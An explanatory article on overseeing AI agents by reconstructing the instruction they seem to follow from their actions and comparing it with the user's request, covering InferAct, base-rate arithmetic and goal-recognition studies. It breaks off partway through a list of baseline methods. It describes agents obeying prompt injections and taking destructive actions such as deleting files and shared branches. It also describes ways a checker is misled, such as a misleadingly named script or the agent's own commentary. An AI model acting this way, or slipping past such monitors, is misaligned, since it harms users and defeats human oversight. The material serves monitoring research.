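# Checking whether an AI agent obeyed by reconstructing its instruction from its actions

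## What does it mean to check an agent by reconstructing its instruction?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a file system, a mail client or a web browser. The user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, called the *request* and written T*. The model picks an action, receives the result as text or a screenshot, and picks the next action, until it stops. The *trajectory*, written S, is the record of the agent's actions and the result it received after each one.

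Someone has to check that the agent's trajectory serves the request, and people do this badly when they have a lot to check. In the study behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the human refusal rate is low even if one discounts the comparison.

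Developers use a second system to check the agent. Usually this is a *direct judge*, a model that is given both the request and the agent's actions and decides whether they match. In checking by reconstruction, the second system is given only the actions and infers the instruction the agent seems to have been following. That guess is then compared with the real request. Translators have long used the same kind of *round trip*, translating a text back into its original language to look for mistakes.

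### The three steps

Suppose a user tells an agent: "move last year's invoices to the archive".

1. **Act.** The agent receives T* and produces S. In this invented case it opens the finance folder, selects the files with last year's date and deletes them.
2. **Reconstruct.** A person or model, the *reconstructor*, reads S without seeing T* and writes down the instruction that best explains it. This is the *reconstructed instruction*, T′. Here it is "delete last year's invoices".
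3. **Compare.** A person or model, the *comparer*, decides whether T′ agrees with T*. Deleting is not archiving, so the check flags the run.

The notation comes from *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024), which calls its version of the check for agents InferAct. The overseer can run the check after the agent has finished or just before an irreversible action. For the invoices, only checking before the action is much use.

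"Agrees" needs a definition, because T′ and T* will almost never be worded identically. Fang and colleagues use *one-way coverage*, which means the check passes if carrying out T′ would also carry out T*. In their example, a shopper asks for a vanity bench, the agent picks a grey one with metal legs, and the reconstructor outputs "buy a grey vanity bench with metal legs". Anyone who buys that has bought a vanity bench, so the run passes. A *two-way match* also requires that carrying out T* would carry out T′. The bench fails this test because the user never mentioned grey or metal, even though the agent had to choose some colour.

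One-way coverage doesn't catch actions that go beyond the request. Suppose an agent asked to archive last year's invoices also deletes the ones from the year before. An accurate reconstructor will report both actions, but the run still passes because carrying out both would carry out the request. A two-way match would flag the deletion, but it would also flag the grey bench.

### What counts as disobeying

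Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, give a definition for single actions. An action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

- it serves the user's instruction, and not some other directive, such as one that an attacker has planted in a web page (a *prompt injection*);
- it has no unauthorised or undesired consequences;
- one can reasonably read it as a step, direct or indirect, towards completing the task.

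An action that breaks any of these is a *misaligned action*. Deleting the invoices breaks at least the second. People seem able to apply the definition consistently. Three annotators independently labelled 2,264 actions, and their agreement was 0.84 on a statistic that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Ning and colleagues count an honest attempt as aligned even when it is clumsy or fails. For example, an agent has done nothing misaligned if it looks for the archive, finds that it has no permission to write there, tries another route and gives up.

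It helps to distinguish between disobeying, misunderstanding and failing. An agent disobeys when it pursues something other than the request. For example, one of the invoices contains a line telling it to erase the folder, and it does so. It misunderstands when it tries to carry out the request but has misread it, perhaps taking "archive" to mean "delete". It fails when it pursues the right goal but does not achieve it.

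An agent that misunderstands its instruction can do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Anthropic blocks dangerous actions whichever of four causes is behind them: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, prompt injection, or a model with a goal of its own, which Anthropic reports not seeing in practice.

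Reconstruction doesn't identify the cause of an action either. If the agent deleted the invoices, "delete last year's invoices" is a fair account of the run whether the agent obeyed a planted line or misread the request. An overseer who wants to stop the deletion doesn't much need to know which. From here on, a run is *disobedient* if it contains at least one misaligned action, whatever the reason.

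An agent that honestly tried and failed should still pass the check, so an overseer who wants to know whether the invoices are in the archive has to look there. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study what they call silent failures, in which the agent misses the goal, raises no error and still answers fluently. They replayed 596 failed runs of a simulated customer-service agent and found that only 66 contained an action that demonstrably made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent had stopped, often after handing the customer over to a human.

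### Why hide the request from the reconstructor

A judge that knows what an agent was supposed to do may see it in the record even if the agent didn't do it. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models both the task and the trajectory for about 1,300 runs on websites and desktop computers, and asked whether each run had succeeded. The models approved too many runs and wrote out reasoning to justify it, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call *agreement bias*. The share of failed runs they caught ranged from 34% with Gemini 2.5 Lite to 78% with GPT-5. A reconstructor that has never seen the instruction "move to the archive" cannot read it into a series of deletions.

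Their remedy was to have the model write down what a good run would look like before it saw the run, which raised the share of failures caught by up to 25 percentage points. This is encouraging for reconstruction, but only indirectly, because their method shows the model the request and at first withholds most of the trajectory, while reconstruction shows the trajectory and withholds the request.

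In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to inspect the agent's work, then added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In most of their reversals, the two Claude judges had investigated and stated the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. But a note that named a source and asserted nothing had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. A request does not assert that the agent complied, so the experiment is a better argument for keeping earlier reviewers' opinions away from the comparer than for hiding the request from the reconstructor.

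The other reason to reconstruct the instruction is to give the comparer less to read. A trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, while T′ is one sentence that can be compared directly with the original instruction. Some compression seems to help. When Ning and colleagues replaced the screenshots in an agent's history with a short description of each step, their detector became more accurate and its time per step fell from 18 seconds to 11. Each description took 41 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), against more than 1,000 for a screenshot. Reducing the entire run to one instruction compresses it much further, and a comparer that reads only T′ can't notice what was left out.

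Hiding the request from the checker also has a drawback. Anthropic tried a version of its automated check that received the agent's actions but none of the user's messages. This version missed fewer dangerous actions than the others, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The third step of a reconstruction check is meant to bring the request back in.

The same engineers removed the agent's commentary from their check's input so that it would "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anyone setting up a reconstructor must also decide whether to remove the commentary. If the agent wrote "archiving old invoices now" just before the deletion, the easiest way to reconstruct the instruction is to copy that line.

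### The four outcomes

The check is right in two of the four possible cases. It correctly passes an agent that obeyed if T′ agrees with T*, and it catches disobedience if T′ and T* disagree, as with "delete last year's invoices".

A *hidden error* is a disobedient run in which T′ still agrees with T*. Suppose the agent deleted the invoices by running a script named "archive_old_invoices". A reconstructor that relies on the script's name will write "archive last year's invoices", and the comparer will find nothing wrong.

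A *false alarm* is a run in which the agent obeyed but the reconstructed instruction doesn't match the user's. For example, the agent moves every invoice to the right place, and the reconstructor writes "free up space in the finance folder". That is a sensible reading of the actions, but it is not what the user asked for.

The overseer sees only the pass or the flag. How often each one is right depends on the mix of runs that went in.

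### What a flag and a pass are worth

Let *b* be the *base rate*, the share of runs that are disobedient. Let *a* be the share of obedient runs in which T′ agrees with T*, and *h* the share of disobedient runs in which it agrees anyway. Of all runs, a share b(1 − h) is disobedient and flagged, and a share (1 − b)(1 − a) is obedient and flagged. A flagged run belongs to one of these two groups, so the chance that it is disobedient is the first group's share of the total:

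P(disobeyed | flag) = b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

The same reasoning for passes gives

P(disobeyed | pass) = bh / [bh + (1 − b)a]

Both are applications of Bayes' rule. The first is the check's *precision*, the share of flags that are right. Its *recall*, the share of disobedient runs that it flags, is 1 − h. (Precision and recall work the same way for single actions.)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are disobedient, and T′ agrees with T* in 80% of the obedient runs and 30% of the disobedient ones. These rates are made up for illustration.

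| | Pass (T′ agrees) | Flag (T′ disagrees) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| Agent disobeyed | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| All runs | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

The check catches 35 of the 50 disobedient runs, a recall of 70%. But it flags 225 runs in total, so only about 16% of its flags are right. Of the 775 runs it passes, 15, or about 2%, are disobedient. Since only 5% of all runs were disobedient, a pass lowers the chance of disobedience only from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 50, and a flag raises it to about 1 in 6.

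The amount by which a flag or a pass changes the odds of disobedience does not depend on the base rate. A flag multiplies the odds by 3.5, because the check flags 70% of disobedient runs and 20% of obedient ones. A pass multiplies them by 0.375, because the check passes 30% of disobedient runs and 80% of obedient ones. If T′ also agreed with T* in 80% of disobedient runs, both multipliers would be 1 and the check would be useless. Testing a reconstructor only on well-behaved agents therefore cannot establish that the check works.

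The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, even though the multipliers stay the same as long as the runs are otherwise similar. If half the runs were disobedient, 78% of flags would be right and 27% of passes wrong. If 1% were disobedient, only 3% of flags would be right. Medical screening has the same problem. The medical guide *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test that detects 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people. In a population where 5% have the condition, 19% of its positive results are correct.

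Better recall would not help the invoice checker much. If it caught all 50 disobedient runs, it would still raise 190 false alarms, and only 21% of its flags would be right. To make half the flags right at the original recall, the false alarms would have to fall from 190 to 35, which means the reconstructed instruction would have to agree with the actual one in more than 96% of obedient runs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate also limits software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

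Detectors for agents have the same limit. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a detector that separated attacked from normal runs fairly well, scoring 0.879 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of runs were attacked, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. The detector did not use reconstruction, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on how a detector works.

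Published precision figures need correcting for how common violations are in real use before anyone relies on them. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. In the benchmark that Ning and colleagues built, 1,000 of the 2,264 actions are misaligned, though they expect most actions in real use to be aligned. On a test set with the benchmark's mix, the illustrative invoice checker would have a precision of 73% instead of 16%, without any change to the checker.

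Checking more often also adds false alarms. If the overseer ran the check at ten points in every run, and each check had an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, 89% of obedient runs would be flagged at least once. In practice the errors would be correlated, so the share would be lower, but still well above 20%.

With a precision of 16%, the check is too imprecise to stop the agent at every flag. Low precision is less of a problem if a flag only sends the run to a person. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their failure detector in roughly this way, to rank runs for review. In the example, a reviewer who reads only the 225 flagged runs reads under a quarter of the total and finds 35 of the 50 disobedient ones.

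## How accurately can an instruction be recovered from actions?

The same actions can carry out many different instructions. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi restaurant, or just somewhere to eat nearby. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* to explain why a reconstructor can only aim for the most likely instruction. Even the best possible reconstructor will therefore sometimes give the wrong instruction when the agent obeyed the real one.

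### Inferring a goal from actions

Researchers in AI planning have studied a simpler version of the problem, which they call *goal recognition*. The observer has a list of possible goals and a record of some of an agent's actions, and has to work out which goal the agent is pursuing. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the *prior*, is the probability of the goal before anyone saw the agent act. The middle term, the *likelihood*, is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way. The observer multiplies the two for every goal on the list and scales the products to add up to 1.

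The prior can come from records of what people usually ask for. The likelihood is harder, because it requires a theory of how agents act on their goals. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, derived it from the cost of plans. For each goal G, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the cost of the plan with those actions minus the cost of the plan without them, then

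P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

β measures how reliably the agent chooses more efficient plans. If the observed actions would be a detour on the way to G, Δ is positive and the likelihood is low.

Suppose a delivery robot starts in the south-west corner of a grid of five by five squares. The kitchen is in the south-east corner, the library in the north-west and the office in the north-east. The robot moves two squares east. With β = 1 and all three destinations equally likely beforehand, the calculation goes like this:

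| Destination | Cheapest route with these moves | Cheapest route without them | Δ | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 63% |
| Office | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 36% |
| Library | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 1% |

The kitchen is the best guess only because the priors are equal. If people send the robot to the office three times as often as to either of the other rooms, the same two moves make the office the best guess, at 63%.

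People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a figure moving through simple mazes and asked which goal it was heading for. The participants' judgments were close to those of a Bayesian model that assumes the figure takes a roughly efficient route. A human reconstructor probably makes the same assumption about an AI agent.

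Language models vary a lot at goal recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or routing deliveries, averaging about 14 possible goals each. When the models saw every action, GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the true goal among its top choices in 79% of puzzles. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, did so in 97%, and a conventional program that counts how many of each goal's necessary steps have occurred did so in 99%.

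GPT-4o scored 45%, and it had done just as well when given only a tenth of the actions. Its guesses seem to have depended mostly on which goals looked plausible, and little on what the agent did. That is a concern for overseers, because such a model would tend to produce an ordinary instruction whatever the agent had done.

GPT-5.4 did worst on the longest plans. In puzzles about dock-worker robots, whose plans averaged 52 actions, it found the goal 54% of the time, against 93% for GPT-OSS. In one block-stacking puzzle, it saw every action but still worked out the wrong final stack. GPT-5.4 might do better if it worked through the steps before scoring. The prompt made the models give their scores before their explanations, and GPT-OSS generated about seven times as many tokens per puzzle as GPT-5.4.

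### A different goal, or the same goal pursued badly

The robot calculation assumed that the robot is fairly good at finding short routes. If β is 0.25 instead of 1, meaning that the robot often takes detours, the probability that it was told to go to the library rises from 1% to 19%. If β is zero, every likelihood is one half and the observer learns nothing from the robot's moves. The observer has to assume something about the robot's competence, because a robot that moves east twice could be heading for the kitchen or taking a bad route to the library.

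Even if we knew that the agent was competent, we could not determine its goal from its actions alone. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) represented goals as *reward functions*, which give each situation a number whose total the agent tries to maximise. They pointed out that many reward functions can explain the same perfectly competent behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. To choose among the candidates, they added criteria such as preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives.

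Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the agent is competent. They described an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour is therefore equally consistent with an agent that is perfectly rational and wants exactly what it did, one that wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action, and one that has no preferences at all. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because these odd explanations are about as simple as any other. The observer needs assumptions about how the agent makes mistakes, and can't get them from the behaviour itself.

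In the invoice example, the agent either followed "delete last year's invoices" competently or followed "archive last year's invoices" badly. A reconstructor that assumes competence will write the first instruction, and the check will flag the deletion. But it will also misread honest attempts that fail. Suppose the agent looks for the archive, finds that it has no permission to write there, and stops. The reconstructor will write something like "check who can write to the archive", and the check will raise a false alarm, because Ning and colleagues' definition counts the attempt as aligned.

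A reconstructor that allowed generously for mistakes would pass the honest attempt, but it might also read the deletions as a botched attempt to archive, which would be a hidden error. Assuming competence seems better where actions can do serious damage, because a false alarm about a failed attempt does less harm than a missed deletion.

### How often people and models get it right

In practice, the reconstructor has no list of goals to choose from and has to write the instruction itself. Berkovitch and colleagues tested this using recordings, made for training agents, of people carrying out assigned tasks on websites and Android phones. Two people who work on language processing and had not seen the recordings before wrote down the most likely task for 50 web sessions and 50 Android sessions. Spring 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same for larger samples.

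A judge then compared each description with the real task. Berkovitch and colleagues counted a full match only if each covered the other, and a partial match if only one did. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" is a partial match for "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh".

| Reconstructor | Sessions | Two-way match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Web | 80% | 13% | 7% |
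| People | Android | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | Web | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Web | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Android | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Android | 57% | 26% | 17% |

On Android, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the real task only 76% of the time. This suggests that they usually drew the same sensible conclusion, and that their mistakes came from information missing from the recordings rather than from careless reading.

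In one web session, for example, a user had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels and chose the only one with that wheel size, which was also the cheapest truck on the page. Both people reconstructing the instruction wrote "book the cheapest truck". Nothing in the session indicated that the wheels mattered, so they relied on their prior about what customers usually want. A reconstructor that does this will raise more false alarms for users with unusual requests.

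The models made mistakes that the people did not. In between 12% and 22% of their descriptions, they named a task that hadn't been accomplished in the session. They often got the order of events wrong and confused whether a setting had ended up on or off, which the people always got right if the task was clear. Confusing on with off is a serious mistake for an overseer, since "turn on backups" and "turn off backups" can involve the same screen and the same button.

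GPT-4's reconstructed instructions tended to be too general, while Gemini's tended to be too specific. GPT-4 also sometimes described an incidental step as the goal. In one shopping session, it wrote that the user wanted to decline product insurance. Both models sometimes included details the user couldn't have known in advance, such as the title of a particular article when the task was to read recent news about Apple stock.

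All of these sessions were successful. Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that each recording fulfilled its task, and they discarded about 5% of the web examples and 17% of the Android ones, mostly because the recording did not fulfil the task or was unreadable. The results therefore show how often T′ agrees with T* in obedient runs, but not in disobedient ones.

### What this means for false alarms

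If the check requires a two-way match, it raises a false alarm whenever the instruction reconstructed from an obedient run matches the original only partly or not at all. When people reconstruct the instructions, this would happen in 20% of the web sessions and 24% of the Android sessions. With the two models, the false alarm rate would be 41% to 56%.

One-way coverage is less strict than a two-way match, because it also accepts partial matches in which T′ is more specific than T*. Berkovitch and colleagues did not report how many partial matches were of this kind, so the false alarm rate could be anywhere from the share of non-matches to the rate for a two-way match. For people, that range is 7% to 20% on the web and 2% to 24% on Android.

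The true figure for people is probably nearer the top of these ranges. When their descriptions differed from the real task, they had usually left out a detail, and carrying out a vaguer instruction doesn't guarantee carrying out the original. Too much detail usually does no harm under one-way coverage, so a reconstructor that errs like Gemini would suit that rule better than one that errs like GPT-4.

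The ranges also depend on how strictly one reads "carrying out". Under the judges' guidelines, "reserve a Chevrolet Colorado truck" does not usually satisfy "reserve a truck", because the user wouldn't know which trucks were available, and the result might differ on another day. Fang and colleagues accept the grey vanity bench, so they would presumably accept the Chevrolet too, and some of the non-matches in the table would pass their check.

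The earlier invoice calculation assumed that T′ agrees with T* in 80% of obedient runs, the rate people achieved on the web under a two-way match. With 5% of runs disobedient and a recall of 70%, about 16% of flags were right. That share would be 6% at GPT-4's false alarm rate on the web, 56%, and 34% if one-way coverage reduced people's false alarm rate there to 7%. But recall would probably fall below 70% under one-way coverage, because it also passes agents that do what the user asked and then do something else.

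### Errors in the comparison

Even with a good reconstruction, the judge comparing it with the original instruction can make mistakes. Berkovitch and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and measured its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. It scored 0.48, which counts as moderate, while people agreed with each other at 0.77 for the web sessions and 0.86 for the Android ones.

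In Yang, Sheng and colleagues' *FC-MIR* (2025), an automatic scorer gave lower scores than people did. Four experts rated a model's summaries of 30 phone sessions, some carried out by software agents. The experts gave the summaries between 56 and 60 points out of 60 for including every necessary action, while the automatic scorer, also a model, gave them 41. If whatever compares the reconstructed instruction with the original were that strict, the check would flag many runs in which the reconstruction was fine.

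An unreliable comparer makes a flag weaker evidence of disobedience. Suppose the comparer reports agreement in 90% of runs where T′ and T* truly agree, and in 10% of runs where they don't. If they truly agree in 80% of obedient runs, it will report agreement in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of those runs. If they truly agree in 30% of disobedient runs, it will report agreement in 34% of them. A flag, meaning a report of disagreement, then multiplies the odds of disobedience by about 2.5, compared with 3.5 for a perfect comparer.

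### Summarising each step and scoring by facts

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) made reconstruction more accurate by splitting it into two stages. A small model first summarises what matters on the screen and what the user did at each step of the session, using the previous and next steps as context. A second model then writes the instruction from the summaries alone.

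The model's summaries tended to include guesses about the user's purpose, which interfered with the second stage. Asking the model to be concise made it leave out important details, so the researchers had it put its guesses in a separate field, which they deleted before passing the summaries on. An overseer could do the same with an agent's trajectory, so that a wrong guess about one early step doesn't affect how the whole run is interpreted.

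They also had to correct the training data for the second stage. The real tasks often contained details that the summaries lacked, so a model trained on them learned to invent details. Removing the unsupported details from the training examples raised the share of the model's stated facts that were correct from 76% to 81%.

The results were measured with BiFact, a method in which a language model breaks both instructions into individual facts. BiFact's *precision* is the share of facts in T′ that are also in T*, and its *recall* is the share of facts in T* that are also in T′. (These describe facts within an instruction, so they differ from the precision and recall of flags.) A combined score, F1, is high only if both are high. On web sessions, the two-stage method raised the F1 of Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, a small model, from 0.66 to 0.75. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.73 in one stage.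 On Android sessions, both scored about 0.63.

BiFact is a good way to find where a reconstructor loses information. In the web sessions, the step summaries lost 16% of the facts in the real task, and the second stage lost 18% of those that remained. Of the facts in the reconstructed instruction, 8% were not in the summaries. Of the rest, 20% were in the summaries but not in the real task.

Recovering most facts on average is much easier than satisfying either matching rule. One-way coverage requires T′ to include every fact in T*. The web tasks contained 4.4 facts on average, and the two-stage method recovered about 75% of them. If it missed facts independently of one another, it would recover all of them in only about 28% of sessions. The misses probably cluster in difficult sessions, which would raise that share, but a recall of 75% still means many false alarms.

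The combined score also treats all facts as equally important. Suppose the request is "buy a vanity bench" and the reconstruction is "buy a grey vanity bench with metal legs". One could break the request into two facts and the reconstruction into four, with two shared, for an F1 of 0.67. The F1 is also 0.67 if the request is "move last year's invoices to the archive" and the reconstruction is "delete last year's invoices", since each has three facts (what to do, to which files, from which year) and they share two. An overseer using BiFact would need to look at which facts differ, because an unexpected "delete" is much more serious than an unexpected "grey".

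The reconstructor also needs more than the end result. In the *FC-MIR* experiments, a small model described 20 real phone sessions from the last screen alone, from selected key frames, or from the full video. On a measure of words shared with the real intention, its descriptions scored 0.40 from the last screen, 0.54 from key frames and 0.53 from the full video. Leaving out redundant frames did little harm, which is encouraging for checking long trajectories.

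### Messier records and newer models

Real phone use is harder to interpret than a recording of a single assigned task. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 90 people who stated what they were doing whenever they switched apps. Models had to divide each stream of actions into separate tasks and describe each one. The researchers used numerical representations of meaning to score how close each description was to the person's own, with a maximum score of 1. Without special training, GPT-4o scored 0.25, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.29 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.32.

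Much of the difficulty was in finding where one task ended and the next began. GPT-4o got these boundaries right only 20% of the time. After training on the benchmark, small open models got nearly all of them right, but the best similarity score was only 0.50. Yan and colleagues examined 100 correctly divided streams and found that most low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details. The trained models also did worse on people whose data they hadn't seen. One model's score fell from 0.47 to 0.32, though another's fell only from 0.49 to 0.45.

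An overseer usually knows where an agent's run starts and ends, so dividing the record matters less. It becomes important when an agent does what the user asked and then also follows a planted instruction, because the reconstructor has to detect two tasks. The similarity scores are a poor guide to how well the check would perform. "Archive last year's invoices" and "delete last year's invoices" would probably count as similar because they differ by only one word.

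The models in all of these free-form tests are at least a year old, and most date from 2024. There don't seem to be comparable tests with the frontier models of late 2026. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on recordings of beginners using programs such as Photoshop and Excel. The models reached only 44.6% accuracy when asked which of nine states the user was in, such as exploring or frustrated. But the actions of beginners experimenting with software are harder to interpret than those of an agent carrying out a request. Someone who keeps pressing "undo" may be confused or carefully refining their work, and the researchers relied on the users' spoken commentary to tell which.

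The 2024 scores are therefore best treated as out of date. Newer models should misread fewer screens and confuse "on" with "off" less often, which would remove many of the errors that separated models from people in Berkovitch and colleagues' tests. But better reading can't recover information that isn't in the record. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating the people's scores of 80% and 76% as a practical upper limit. A model that knew a particular user's habits might still beat those scores, because it would have a better prior than a stranger does.

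### Requests that leave no trace

An agent can sometimes obey an instruction without revealing what it was told. In one of Berkovitch and colleagues' examples, the task was "turn WiFi on", but the user opened the settings, saw that the WiFi was already on and stopped. The people reconstructing the task wrote "show WiFi settings", which is the natural reading of those actions. Under either matching rule this is a false alarm, because showing the settings would not turn the WiFi on.

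Cohen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the instruction was "delete all emails from sender X" but there were no emails from that sender. The record shows a search with no results, and the user might equally have wanted to read, forward or count the emails. Instructions of the form "open this app, and install it if necessary" are hard to recover for the same reason when the app is already installed.

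These cases may explain much of the apparent error on Android. Cohen and colleagues had experts write new descriptions of 100 Android sessions based on what the sessions showed. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 25% of the facts in the original tasks, but 14% of those in the experts' descriptions. The researchers concluded that many facts in the original tasks were not, or could not have been, carried out in the recorded sessions.

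Disobedience can produce the same reconstruction, which makes the overseer's job harder. An agent that opens the WiFi settings, finds the WiFi off and leaves it off also looks like it was following the instruction "show WiFi settings". A comparer that reads only T′ can't distinguish this agent from the one that found the WiFi already on.

Prohibitions are also hard to recover. Suppose the user says "archive last year's invoices, but leave anything marked confidential where it is". An obedient agent moves the other files, and the reconstructor will probably write "archive last year's invoices". Following that instruction would move the confidential files too, so the check flags a run in which the agent obeyed. To recover the prohibition, the reconstructor would have to infer that the agent left the untouched files where they were on purpose.

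The reconstructor could partly fix this by reporting what the agent found as well as what it seemed to want. From "Opened the WiFi settings; WiFi was already on", the comparer can tell that the request needed no further action. "Searched for emails from X; found none" is also more useful than "search for emails from X", although it still doesn't show that the agent would have deleted any it found.

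## How has the check been built for AI agents, and what did its first tests find?

InferAct, which Fang and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, runs the check just before an agent does something hard to undo. They tested it on agents that shopped online, answered questions using Wikipedia and did chores in a simulated house.

### How InferAct works

In one of their examples, a user asks for white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, easy to install and under $90. The agent finds a shade that comes in custom sizes and tries to buy it. InferAct then goes through up to five steps:

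1. **Trigger.** The user has listed some *critical actions* in advance, meaning actions with serious consequences. Here the only one is clicking "Buy Now". When the agent attempts it, InferAct holds the action back and starts the check.
2. **Infer.** A model reads the agent's actions and their results, S, and writes T′. In this case, T′ is a request for a white blackout shade "that can be custom cut to size" for under $30.
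3. **Test for completion.** A model decides whether completing T′ would also complete T*, which is the one-way coverage rule. The price is no problem, since anything under $30 is also under $90. But a shade that comes in custom sizes isn't necessarily 66 by 66 inches, and the model answers no.
4. **Test for progress.** If the agent might still be partway through the task, the model also decides whether T′ is on the right track towards T*. InferAct skips this step for shopping, because the purchase ends the task.
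5. **Alert.** If T′ fails the tests that apply, InferAct alerts the user, who decides whether the agent has gone wrong and can tell it what to do differently.

A direct judge approved the same purchase because the seller could make the shade in the right size. The user might have been happy with a shade cut to 66 inches, but nothing in T′ indicates that the agent had chosen that size.

The progress test matters when a critical action comes in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent has to clean a bar of soap and put it in a cabinet. Just before the agent starts cleaning, the reconstructor may infer only "clean a bar of soap", which doesn't cover the whole request. Without the progress test, InferAct would flag the agent even though it was doing everything right. In Fang and colleagues' example, flagging the agent is correct because it couldn't find a bar of soap and was about to clean a soap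 bottle instead.

InferAct checks only actions on the list of critical actions. If the user in the invoice example had listed deleting files but not moving them, the agent could move the invoices to a public folder without triggering a check. Fang and colleagues could write their lists by hand because their agents had only a few possible actions. They leave the problem of finding risky actions automatically to future work.

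### What the two models can see

InferAct's comparer receives the trajectory as well as the two instructions, so the check isn't a pure round trip. The trajectory can reveal details that T′ left out. But the comparer could also bypass T′ and compare the actions directly with the request, which would bring back the agreement bias that hiding the request is meant to prevent. Fang and colleagues don't report results for a comparer given only T′ and T*, so their tests don't show how well the reconstructed instruction would work alone.

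The household version is even closer to a direct judge. The reconstructor writes what the agent "successfully completed" or "failed to complete", and the comparer is prompted to judge whether the agent is correctly completing the user's task, with no mention of coverage. Reporting failed attempts as such is sensible because it gives the comparer a chance to recognise an honest attempt.

The reconstructor should not see the request, but the request can leak into the trajectory through the thoughts that the agent in these tests wrote before each action. In the shades example, the agent's first thought mentions shades of the right size. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) explain in *InferAct*, an earlier version of the paper, that they removed these thoughts because they might reveal the task.

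The shopping site could also leak the instruction to the reconstructor. The simulated shop in *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows the agent the user's instruction along with the current page. If the instruction stayed in the record, the reconstructor could copy it. Fang and colleagues don't say whether they removed it. The search results in their printed example don't include it, which suggests that they did, but one shortened example is weak evidence.

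Even with a clean page, the agent's own search revealed nearly the whole instruction: "white blackout shades 66x66 inches easy to install price < 90.00". A reconstructor that copied this search would have produced a T′ that agreed with T*, and the check might have passed the wrong purchase. The reconstructor avoided this by describing the product the agent was about to buy. An overseer who builds a similar check could tell the reconstructor to give more weight to the agent's final action than to its searches.

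### The tests

The agent in the main tests was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from November 2023. It attempted 300 shopping tasks in WebShop, 300 HotPotQA questions that each require several facts from Wikipedia, and 134 chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house. The critical actions were buying a product, giving a final answer, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object. In ALFWorld, InferAct also ran when the agent finished.

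| Task | Succeeded | Failed | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 90 | 182 | 28 |
| HotPotQA | 172 | 68 | 60 |
| ALFWorld | 87 | 18 | 29 |

The detectors had to separate the failed runs from the successful ones. Runs in which the agent got stuck went straight to the user.

Fang and colleagues compared InferAct with five other ways of prompting a model, all of which show it the request and the trajectory together:

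- A *direct prompt* asks whether the trajectory is correct.
- *Self-consistency* asks the same question five times and takes the majority answer.
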